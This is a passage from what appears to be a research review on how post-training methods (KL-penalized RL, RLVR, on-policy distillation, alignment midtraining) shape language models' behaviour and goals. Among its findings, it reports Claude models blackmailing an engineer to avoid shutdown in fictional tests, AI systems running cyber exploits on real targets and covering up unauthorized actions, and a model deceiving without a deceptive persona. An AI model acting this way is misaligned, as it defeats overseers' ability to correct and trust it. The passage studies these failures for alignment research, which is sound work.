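The value of β also matters. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out its effect when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. For the optimum to be correct 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the base policy is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Two recipes with the same β can therefore have quite different optima just because one starts from a better model.

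The theorem still applies directly in some 2026 work. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents built on proprietary models whose parameters the researchers could not train. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones, so that the survivors approximate samples from $\pi^*$. It beat prompting on three agent benchmarks and, with enough computation, also beat GRPO training of open models. The theorem applies whatever recipe produced the proprietary model, because any policy can serve as the prior and the researchers choose β themselves.

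### Removing the penalty

When β is zero in the three-answer example, the objective is the probability of giving a rewarded answer. Any policy that splits all its probability between the two rewarded answers is therefore optimal. For example, a policy with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1, and so does one with 0, 1 and 0.

The 2022 paper warned about a different problem. It argued that without the penalty, the optimum collapses onto the single highest-reward response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. This is true when one response scores higher than all others, which is likely with a reward model that outputs fine-grained scores. But a program that checks answers gives every correct response the same score. Collapse is then one of infinitely many optima, and we can't predict from the objective alone whether it will happen.

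*DAPO* gives its reason for removing the penalty in one short paragraph, which is that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point anyway. The paper reports that the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rises from 30 with plain GRPO to 50 as the developers add their techniques one at a time. Removing the penalty is not one of the listed steps, so the results don't show what it contributed.

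DAPO limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so that training stops pushing the ratio up once it reaches 1.28. But the old probability comes from the policy that generated the current batch, not from the base policy, so the increases can compound. A token that starts at probability 0.01 could pass 0.8 after 18 rounds of such increases. Because clipping doesn't bound the total distance from the base policy, it can't replace the penalty in the theorem.

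Other developers differed on whether to remove the KL penalty. Dymetman lists Liu and colleagues (2025) as also advocating removal, and describes the GRPO objective used for DeepSeek-R1 as including the penalty. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, name Meng and colleagues (2025) as another group that removed it, but kept it themselves after trying to train without it. They were training small Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. Training collapsed easily when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0, but was stable when β was 0.0001.

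The theorem doesn't explain why a penalty with β = 0.0001 would help. With a reward difference of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10000}$, so it hardly differs from a policy that is always correct. The penalty presumably helped by steadying training, which the theorem doesn't describe. Liao and colleagues suggest that they may have needed it because of their kind of task. Their result and DAPO's come from different models, tasks and training set-ups, so they don't contradict each other, but they do show that "reasoning models don't need the penalty" is too broad.

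### A preference for nearby solutions

Step 4 is to check whether anything else in a penalty-free recipe has the same effect as the penalty. The best candidate is training the model on its own samples. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the starting policy in KL divergence, with or without a penalty.

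In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then measured success on the new task and performance on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new ability while barely changing old ones, whereas improving it through SFT consistently weakened old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

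To find out why, the researchers trained a three-layer network, small enough to train to completion, to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then retrained it to name any even digit when shown an even digit and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many different policies were perfectly correct. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digit task alone, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation, whichever training method they used, compared with 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the network's weights was a much worse predictor.

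(The divergence that predicts forgetting best averages over the starting policy's outputs, the reverse of the direction in the KL penalty. In the digit experiment, the penalty's direction did nearly as well, at 93%.)

Further comparisons suggest that the cause is training on the model's own samples, not learning from incorrect responses. A method that samples from the model and learns only from correct responses behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from incorrect responses behaved like SFT.

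Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting policy. In the three-answer example, that policy gives the wrong answer probability 0 and rescales the other two to 2/3 and 1/3. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the penalized optimum approaches the same policy. If the theorem described real training, the Bayesian picture would hold almost unchanged without the penalty, and a model trained on checkable answers would be its base policy conditioned on being correct.

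There are good reasons to doubt that the result holds exactly under ordinary training. The argument alternates two exact steps, keeping the correct responses and then fitting the policy to them as closely as possible, whereas ordinary training takes many small gradient steps. Suppose each of the three answers has its own parameter, a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities, and training follows the gradient of the expected reward. As in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture model, the gradient for an answer's parameter is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start this is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for one correct answer and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the other, so the likelier answer's share of the correct responses grows. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at about 0.92 and 0.07, far from 2/3 and 1/3.

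The digit experiment raises a similar doubt. The task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate which labels would make the network perfectly accurate while moving it as little as possible from its starting point. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. If forgetting tracks KL divergence as closely as they found, reinforcement learning hadn't reached the nearest solution even in this small network.

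Dymetman gives another reason why real policies may not end up at the base model conditioned on correctness, which spreads its probability over all correct responses in the base model's proportions. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct response, but matching this distribution requires coordinated choices at every token. In Dymetman's example, a three-token sequence is correct when its first and last tokens match, and the policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. Such a policy can't represent the conditioned base model. With the penalty at β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine correct sequences, although the same kind of policy could have come much closer to the conditioned base model. A small penalty therefore does not guarantee diversity either.

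Dymetman also cites growing evidence that models trained on checkable answers do better than their base models on the first attempt but can do worse when allowed many attempts. A base model conditioned on correctness would never do worse than the original on the problems it trained on. Researchers usually test on new problems, which makes the comparison less clean, but the pattern looks more like concentration than conditioning.

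So the restated result for penalty-free RLVR is fairly weak. If training succeeds, the model answers the training problems correctly. It probably stays closer to its starting policy than a model trained by SFT on arbitrary correct answers would. Which correct answers it gives most often depends on the algorithm and the model, and no formula describes the finished policy. Anyone who treats the trained model as a conditioned version of the base model, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* did for penalized training, would need to show that these differences don't affect their conclusion.

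### The identity in on-policy distillation

Recipes that end in distillation bring the penalty back in another form. On-policy distillation minimizes the divergence from the student $\pi$ to the teacher $\pi_T$. Take any reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that gives every token some probability, then add and subtract its logarithm. As *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows, the result is

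$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is the KL-penalized objective with reward $\ln(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and β = 1. By the theorem, the optimum is the reference policy times the exponential of this reward, which is the teacher. So the Bayesian result holds for a student that learns from a specialist trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty, even though it fails for the specialist itself.

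The rest of the checklist still applies. The identity holds token by token, which is how developers usually train the student. It also requires the divergence to run from student to teacher, so it doesn't apply to Micius-Flash, whose developers reversed the direction. The teacher's probabilities are computed on partial responses that the student writes. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the reliability of the teacher's scores on this text therefore needs checking.

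The reward in this identity depends on an arbitrary choice of reference policy, so it would be a mistake to read it as the student's goal. Suppose the teacher gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the last two are correct. With the base policy as reference, the rewards are about −1.9, 1.1 and 1.1, which makes the two correct answers equally good. With a uniform reference, the rewards are about −1.2, 0.6 and −0.1, which makes the second answer much better than the third, even though the training and the student are the same in both cases.

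The starting checkpoint is the natural reference for measuring what the teacher's training added. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) analyzes the ideal case, in which the teacher is the exact optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning from that checkpoint. The logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the checkpoint's then equals the teacher's reward divided by β, plus a constant. In the three-answer example, the teacher would give the answers probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The log ratios are about −0.42, 0.58 and 0.58, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 1 shifted down by 0.42. At the start of distillation, the student's gradient also points in the same direction as it would if the student trained directly on the teacher's reward.

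Now suppose the teacher trained without a penalty and ended at 0.01, 0.92 and 0.07, as in the gradient calculation above. The logarithms are about −4.2, 1.5 and −0.4. If we read them as rewards, we would conclude that training had discouraged the third answer, which in fact earned full reward every time. Its logarithm is negative because training concentrated probability on the other correct answer, and the student will still copy that concentration.

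To understand a distilled model's goals, then, we have to ask how its teacher was trained, and repeat the four-step check for every teacher. Sometimes a single teacher is built from several models, which also need examining. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) constructs a teacher by shifting the student's base model by the difference between two other models, one better at the task than the other. This teacher is also the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective, where the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. What the student learns therefore depends on every difference between those two models, including differences the developer did not intend.

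A developer can also make the student overshoot the teacher. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* multiplies the implied reward by a factor λ, which is the same as setting β to 1/λ. With λ = 2 and teacher probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the student's optimal probabilities are about 0.005, 0.66 and 0.33. The student is then further from the base policy than the teacher is, so tests of the teacher's behaviour would not cover the student's.

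### An empirical case: alignment pretraining

Most findings in alignment come from experiments rather than proofs. The check still works, but the assumptions are the features of the experiment, and step 4 usually requires another experiment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining a model on descriptions of AI systems behaving badly makes it behave worse. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. To measure the effect, they wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown.

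On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, about 1% of the data, raised this rate to 51%. Adding a similar amount about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it to 9%. The rate also fell on questions with no matching documents, from 40% to 6%.

All the models then went through the same post-training, SFT followed by DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Most of the benefit of the good examples survived post-training, but the harm from bad examples disappeared, and the model trained on more text about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary data.

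Tice and colleagues found that text about well-behaved AIs makes a model choose better actions. The assumptions are a small model, post-training with SFT and DPO, and two-option questions answered in a single turn. The post-training algorithm seems the weakest of these assumptions, since by 2026 most major recipes included RLVR. The paper lists the lack of RLVR among its limitations and leaves open whether the effect survives it.

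The KL theorem suggests one reason for concern. DPO is derived from the KL-penalized objective, whose optimum multiplies the base policy's odds by a factor that depends on the reward, so a base policy that favours aligned actions would keep that advantage. Without the penalty, the objective does nothing to preserve it. This is only a possible explanation, partly because the models also went through SFT, which the theorem doesn't cover.

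*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested models similar in size to o4-mini using about 340 million tokens of documents from the original study. OpenAI added the documents in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. One model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs, and one skipped the stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

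On the original study's questions, the three models still came out in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On more realistic tests the effect mostly vanished:

- In chat, the models that had read about good and bad AIs mostly scored alike, and both did as well as or better than the model that had read neither. Reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than how the AIs in the documents behaved.
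- In agentic tasks, which included chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

This answers the practical question for one recipe, but it doesn't show that RLVR was responsible. OpenAI also changed the model's size, left out safety training and had the model reason before each answer. The original study did not test chat or agentic tasks, so the effect might have been absent on those tasks even after SFT and DPO. The timing of the documents is a less likely explanation, since Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

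A later experiment came closer to changing the algorithm alone. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and control models on unrelated text. They then trained all the models on assignments where the charter and the cheapest bid led to the same choice, and tested them on assignments where the two conflicted.

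With SFT as the middle step, reading about the charter raised Gemma-4-26B-A4B's rate of charter-following choices by 34%. When reinforcement learning replaced SFT and the models wrote no reasoning, the difference was 8%, and they mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, reinforcement learning only slightly reduced the existing benefit. The model often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This suggests that the training changed how the model used its knowledge of the charter without erasing it.

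The content of the later training mattered even more than the algorithm. In GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, 90% of choices followed the charter after SFT on the ambiguous examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so an evaluator who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the setting is artificial, but the drop is too large to be ordinary noise.

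Other work also suggests that "does it survive RLVR?" was too coarse a question. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, found that the benefits of training on documents about the company's constitution for its models could persist through later reinforcement learning. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that post-training on code may preserve values from midtraining better than post-training on helpfulness does. A checklist entry that names only the algorithm would omit both the content of the documents and the subject of the later training.

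The remaining finding is narrower than the original. Documents about well-behaved AIs can improve a model's choices in situations like those the documents describe, and some of that improvement can outlast RLVR. Whether it extends to agentic work depends on the documents and on everything the model learns afterwards, and a small amount of conflicting data may undo it. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, now says that alignment pretraining is not a one-size-fits-all solution under production post-training, and is studying how it interacts with the rest of the recipe.

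## Modelling the pipeline in use now

A theorist can respond to changing training methods by modelling the ones developers use today and accepting that the model may not last. People rely on today's systems in the meantime, and the theorist can test predictions about them straight away. Much more capable systems may also come from similar methods.

### The argument for prosaic alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made that last argument in 2016. He called an AI system prosaic if it could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of someone building one above 10%. If prosaic systems are possible, researchers already know roughly what they will have to align, so they have little reason to wait. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research would be worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived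 within 15 years, and an early system is more likely to be prosaic.

Some researchers thought that nobody could align a prosaic system. Christiano replied that the evidence for this was weak, and that stronger evidence would be valuable because developers would then know they had to rely on coordination instead of a late technical fix.

He also put a limit on how much not knowing the details can slow the work. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on some unknown feature of training, and the most likely possibility has probability $p$. A researcher who bets on that possibility is right with probability $p$, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most $1/p$. This is less reassuring the more finely we describe the recipe. The factor is about 1.1 if we are 90% sure that developers will keep training models on their own samples, but 20 if we give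 a 5% chance to one exact order of stages with one exact loss function.

The argument therefore supports work on the parts of current training that are likely to persist. It gives much less support to modelling one developer's training process in detail. Christiano himself thought that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as the architecture and the optimizer.

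Later defenders emphasize testing more. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks in favour of work it can validate on today's models. One example is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being evaluated, in which simply steering the model's internal activations worked better than more complex methods. Simpler approaches could also turn out to work better in training theory, but theorists will only find out by testing them.

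In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. On this view, a theory could predict every current model correctly and still fail on the systems that matter most. Tests on current models still help rule out theories, because a theory that fails them is unlikely to do better later.

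### How the stages affect one another

Many 2026 recipes end in on-policy distillation. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how this stage depends on the SFT and RLVR around it. The paper uses a simplified pipeline with one student, Qwen3-4B-Base, and one teacher, Qwen3-14B. The researchers changed one stage at a time and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

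The study proves no theorem, but it does have a model behind it. The effect of distillation depends on how well the student and the teacher fit each other at the start, and every earlier stage can change that fit. The researchers measure the outcome as the share of the gap to the teacher that the student closes:

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{teacher}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

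where $A$ is accuracy. Without any preparation, distillation raised the student from 18.9% to 29.2%. The teacher scored 42.1%, so the student closed 10.3 of 23.2 points, or 44% of the gap.

Larger teachers did not help. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one lowered the student's final accuracy from 32.7% to about 29%. KL divergence was a poor guide to which teacher would work. For two smaller students, the largest teacher was the closest in KL divergence at the start but gave the worst result. A better guide was the fraction of the student's tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did. It identified the best teacher for two students out of three, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

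The most important result for theory is that distillation lowered the score of a student that had already been through RLVR. The score fell from 38.5% to 28.4%, even as the student's KL divergence from the teacher shrank. The same stage with the same teacher had added 10.3 points to the student that had not been through RLVR. The two students finished within a point of each other, so distillation seems to have erased the advantage from RLVR.

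Other kinds of preparation helped. A short round of SFT on the original teacher's correct solutions raised the final score from 29.2% to 35.3%. Improving the teacher with RLVR raised the score to 42.2%, and combining the two raised it to 43.8%. All four runs had the same number of distillation steps, but the prepared ones used more training overall. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own correct solutions left the teacher's accuracy unchanged, and its student did no better.

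The order of stages mattered too. Acikgoz and colleagues applied RLVR to students that had similar accuracy after either distillation or SFT. The distilled students ended at 38.5 to 43.1%, and the SFT students at 33.4 to 36.8%.

These numbers depend on the teacher being a separate, larger model. In MOPD, the teachers usually start from the student's own checkpoint, so they should fit the student better. Nemotron 3 Ultra is closer to the study's setup in one respect, because NVIDIA ran RLVR on the student, then a light SFT warmup, then distillation. The study did not test that sequence, but its results suggest that Ultra would have done worse without the warmup, and NVIDIA could check this.

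### The teacher as a reward model

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* offers an explanation of how a student can match its teacher better and better while its answers get worse. Its simplified model uses the previous section's identity for on-policy distillation, with a uniform reference policy. Matching the teacher is then the same as maximizing a reward plus an entropy bonus. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it, and the entropy measures how spread out the student's distribution is. The model holds the distribution of partial responses fixed during each update and then refreshes it with new text from the student.

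In the successful experiments, other researchers had made the teachers by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own 1.5-billion-parameter starting checkpoint. Distillation from the better teacher, which scored 39.3% on three years of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, raised the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%. The experimenters then looked for problems that only the distilled student could solve. They found none after giving the original student up to 1,024 attempts at each candidate and checking solutions by hand. Distillation had made correct answers easier to sample without extending the range of problems the student could solve.

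In total, the original student solved 73 problems and the distilled one 65. Only the original student got the extra attempts, so this difference doesn't show that distillation narrowed the student's abilities.

The failed pairing had Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. The training loss converged normally and accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's responses, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive.

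The researchers could find the cause without training anything. They ranked the original student's responses by their average score under the teacher's probabilities. High-scoring responses were more often correct in the successful pairing, but in the failed one they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. Distillation then amplified the high-scoring responses in both cases.

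The way distillation scores tokens may explain why repetition gets high scores. At any point in a response, a token's average score is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be above zero. Once a response is stuck in a loop, both models put almost all their probability on the same next token, and the score is close to zero. Ordinary text scores lower because the two models' predictions differ more.

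This is over-optimization with the teacher as the proxy, and the researchers treated it that way. When they excluded from training any response that hit the length limit, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the same fix added only half a point. Accuracy was highest, at 16.4%, when the student had already been through SFT, although that student was also stronger to begin with.

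The analysis applies to recipes that score the student's own tokens against a fixed teacher, as the simplest version of MOPD does. Most MOPD teachers resemble the successful pairing because they start from the student's checkpoint. The teachers from different pipelines that NVIDIA had trouble merging look more like the failed one.

The researchers, like Acikgoz and colleagues, used small models and one teacher at a time, while DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers and much of its training is agentic. In its agenda, AISI asks theorists to catalogue such gaps between models and practice, and either explain them or show that they don't matter. Nobody has yet done this for distillation.

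### Whether these models predict goals

Both distillation studies measure accuracy, so neither predicts what a model will try to do. But a researcher could adapt the ranking test in *Gains and Collapse* by collecting a student's responses in situations where it might deceive someone or break a rule, then checking whether the teacher gives the bad responses higher probability than the good ones. A teacher that never deceives anyone might still favour deception in the student's text, just as Qwen3-4B favoured repetition that it hardly ever produced. It is unknown whether dispositions transfer as repetition did, but the test would take few resources.

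Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied goals more directly. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that in fictional scenarios, its Claude models and those of other developers sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was something the training lacked. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, so in an agentic scenario the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs in stories behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

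The researchers then compared ways to fill the gap. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time to begin with.

- About 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations only lowered the rate to 15%.
- Examples of the same kind in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to about 3%.
- Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice did at least as well with a tenth as much text. When the researchers left out the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

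Training on near-copies of the test also failed to improve the model's results on separate audits, while the advice data improved them despite looking much less like the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements survived later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, so their persistence is weak evidence about training that rewards only results. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage it.

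Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic account in another Anthropic document, *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

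The two documents conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues had to reject several reasonable datasets before they found ones that generalized, so poor generalization was common in their work too. They had no theory that predicted which datasets would generalize. Their explanation for the advice data, that it teaches reasons as well as actions, came after the result. It then led them to try documents about the constitution, which also worked, so at least one prediction based on it has succeeded.

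A theory of alignment fine-tuning alone would not be enough to predict a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

Fixing a known failure may not need much theory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to mitigate ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and refine their proposals against public benchmarks. The best methods generalised to a held-out benchmark, multi-turn behavioural audits and models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If this kind of search works as well wherever a benchmark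 exists, theory is most needed for failures that nobody can yet measure. But immediate testing, one of the main attractions of modelling current systems, is least available for those failures.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of current training that makes predictions about goals. To predict text well, a model has to represent the people and fictional characters who appear in it, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to the theory, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

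This gives a rule for predicting the effect of a training example: it will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. In earlier work, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people. The rule predicts this kind of change, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. But someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. When researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broader misalignment did not appear, although the responses were essentially the same.

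Results like these came before the paper, so they are better evidence that the theory fits known results than that it predicts new ones. The rule is also loose, since several characters might give the same response for different reasons.

The rule concerns the content of the training data rather than the algorithm, so a new loss function does not automatically make it obsolete. But it assumes that post-training mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining, and heavier reinforcement learning could make that false. Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch to play Go learned to pursue a goal without any personas to draw on. They expect that massively scaling up post-training would give a language model more opportunities to learn goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona. Training in settings with no human counterpart, such as running factories from raw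 sensor data, might have the same effect.

They also describe how a system could deceive people without any deceptive persona. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a character who lies about it, or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. An auditor who looked for dishonest traits in each character would miss the second case.

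There is little evidence on how far this has gone. Marks and colleagues say they have not found the theory less predictive during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but they call this an intuition.

One of their experiments shows that post-training changes more than the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a task the model liked if a coin landed heads and one it disliked if the coin landed tails. When the model continued the message, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each side about 50%. Sonnet's preferences had affected its prediction of a coin flip in the user's text. This could mean that the Assistant's traits leak into other text, or that the network has preferences of its own, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

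It is also unclear how to apply the rule to on-policy distillation. The student writes the response itself, and training makes some of its tokens more likely and others less, so there is no single response to infer a character from.

### Undisclosed recipes and open substitutes

Explaining the blackmail results required knowing that almost none of Claude 4's safety training data involved tools. A theorist outside Anthropic could not have worked this out from the training algorithm.

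Anthropic has disclosed some of what goes into its alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues report that it includes documents about the constitution, SFT on answers to difficult questions, and a diverse set of reinforcement learning environments. They say Anthropic has used these techniques for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and that it trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test. They leave out parts of the method, including how much of each component goes into a production model, and warn that undocumented details might matter to anyone trying to replicate the work.

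Theorists know least about the training that shapes a model's personality, which is one of the stages most relevant to the model's goals. Lambert describes this training as essential at leading laboratories but not well established in the academic literature.

Olmo 3 is a good open pipeline for studying SFT, DPO and RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI released it with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so a theorist can change one stage and rerun everything after it. It has no stage that merges specialist teachers, so a theorist can't test a theory of MOPD on it unchanged, but could add such a stage by following the procedure that Ma and colleagues published.

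Small open experiments don't always predict what happens in a leading developer's models, as OpenAI's attempt to reproduce the alignment pretraining results showed. Researchers using an open pipeline can establish that an effect is possible, but only the developer can find out whether it occurs in its own models.

### Whether the parts outlast the recipe

Theoretical models of the current training pipeline go out of date when developers change it. In the autumn of 2026, Muse Glimmer 30B's training put reinforcement learning after distillation, so a theory that treated distillation as the last stage would not have described that pipeline. Similarly, the KL-penalty theorem stopped applying to reasoning models when their developers dropped the penalty.

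The usual reply is that developers keep reusing the same parts, so an account of one part remains useful in the next recipe. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It compares which stored weights changed in five models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint and went through RLVR with different data and algorithms. In the layer reported in detail, the overlap between pairs of models was 0.55 to 0.60, where 1 means exactly the same weights changed and chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. When the researchers rotated the weights in a way that left the network's outputs unchanged, the extra overlap disappeared, which suggests that the pattern comes from the pretrained model and not from the RLVR recipe.

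The effect is real, but smaller than the paper suggests when it describes updates as largely invariant to the training recipe. It also concerns where the weights change, which is very different from the model's goals.

Over-optimization is a better example of a recurring problem. Researchers first studied it in reward models fitted to human preferences, and *Gains and Collapse* reports it in distillation, where there is no separate reward model. Researchers knew from the older theory what to look for in distillation, and a standard remedy for exploited rewards worked, at least in part.

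Knowing the parts of a pipeline is not enough to predict what it will do. In experiments by Acikgoz and colleagues, the same distillation stage raised one student's score by ten points and lowered another's by ten, depending only on their earlier training. A theory of distillation meant to outlast the current recipe would need to account for the student's condition at the start of the stage. For mathematical ability, the fraction of tokens that the teacher would reinforce is a crude attempt to measure that condition. For goals, the nearest equivalent is the set of personas a model has learned by the time post-training begins, which nobody can yet measure well.

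## Proving results that do not depend on the recipe

Theorists don't have to redo their work for each new training pipeline if they can leave the pipeline out of their assumptions. A good test of this approach is the question of how far a developer can optimize a proxy reward before true quality stops improving, because researchers have kept asking it as recipes changed. The first good answer, in 2022, was a pair of curves fitted to measurements, and by September 2026 there was a theorem stated without reference to any training algorithm.

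### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as their standard of true quality, to avoid paying for human judgements throughout training. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies while recording the gold score.

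They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. This involves no training, and the KL divergence from the base policy is ln n − (n−1)/n. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

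where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy would partly select for noise, but the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in the gold score to proxies failing on responses unlike those they were trained on.

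Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training earlier. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, so when developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty in 2025, they broke an assumption of the Bayesian theorem but not of this curve.

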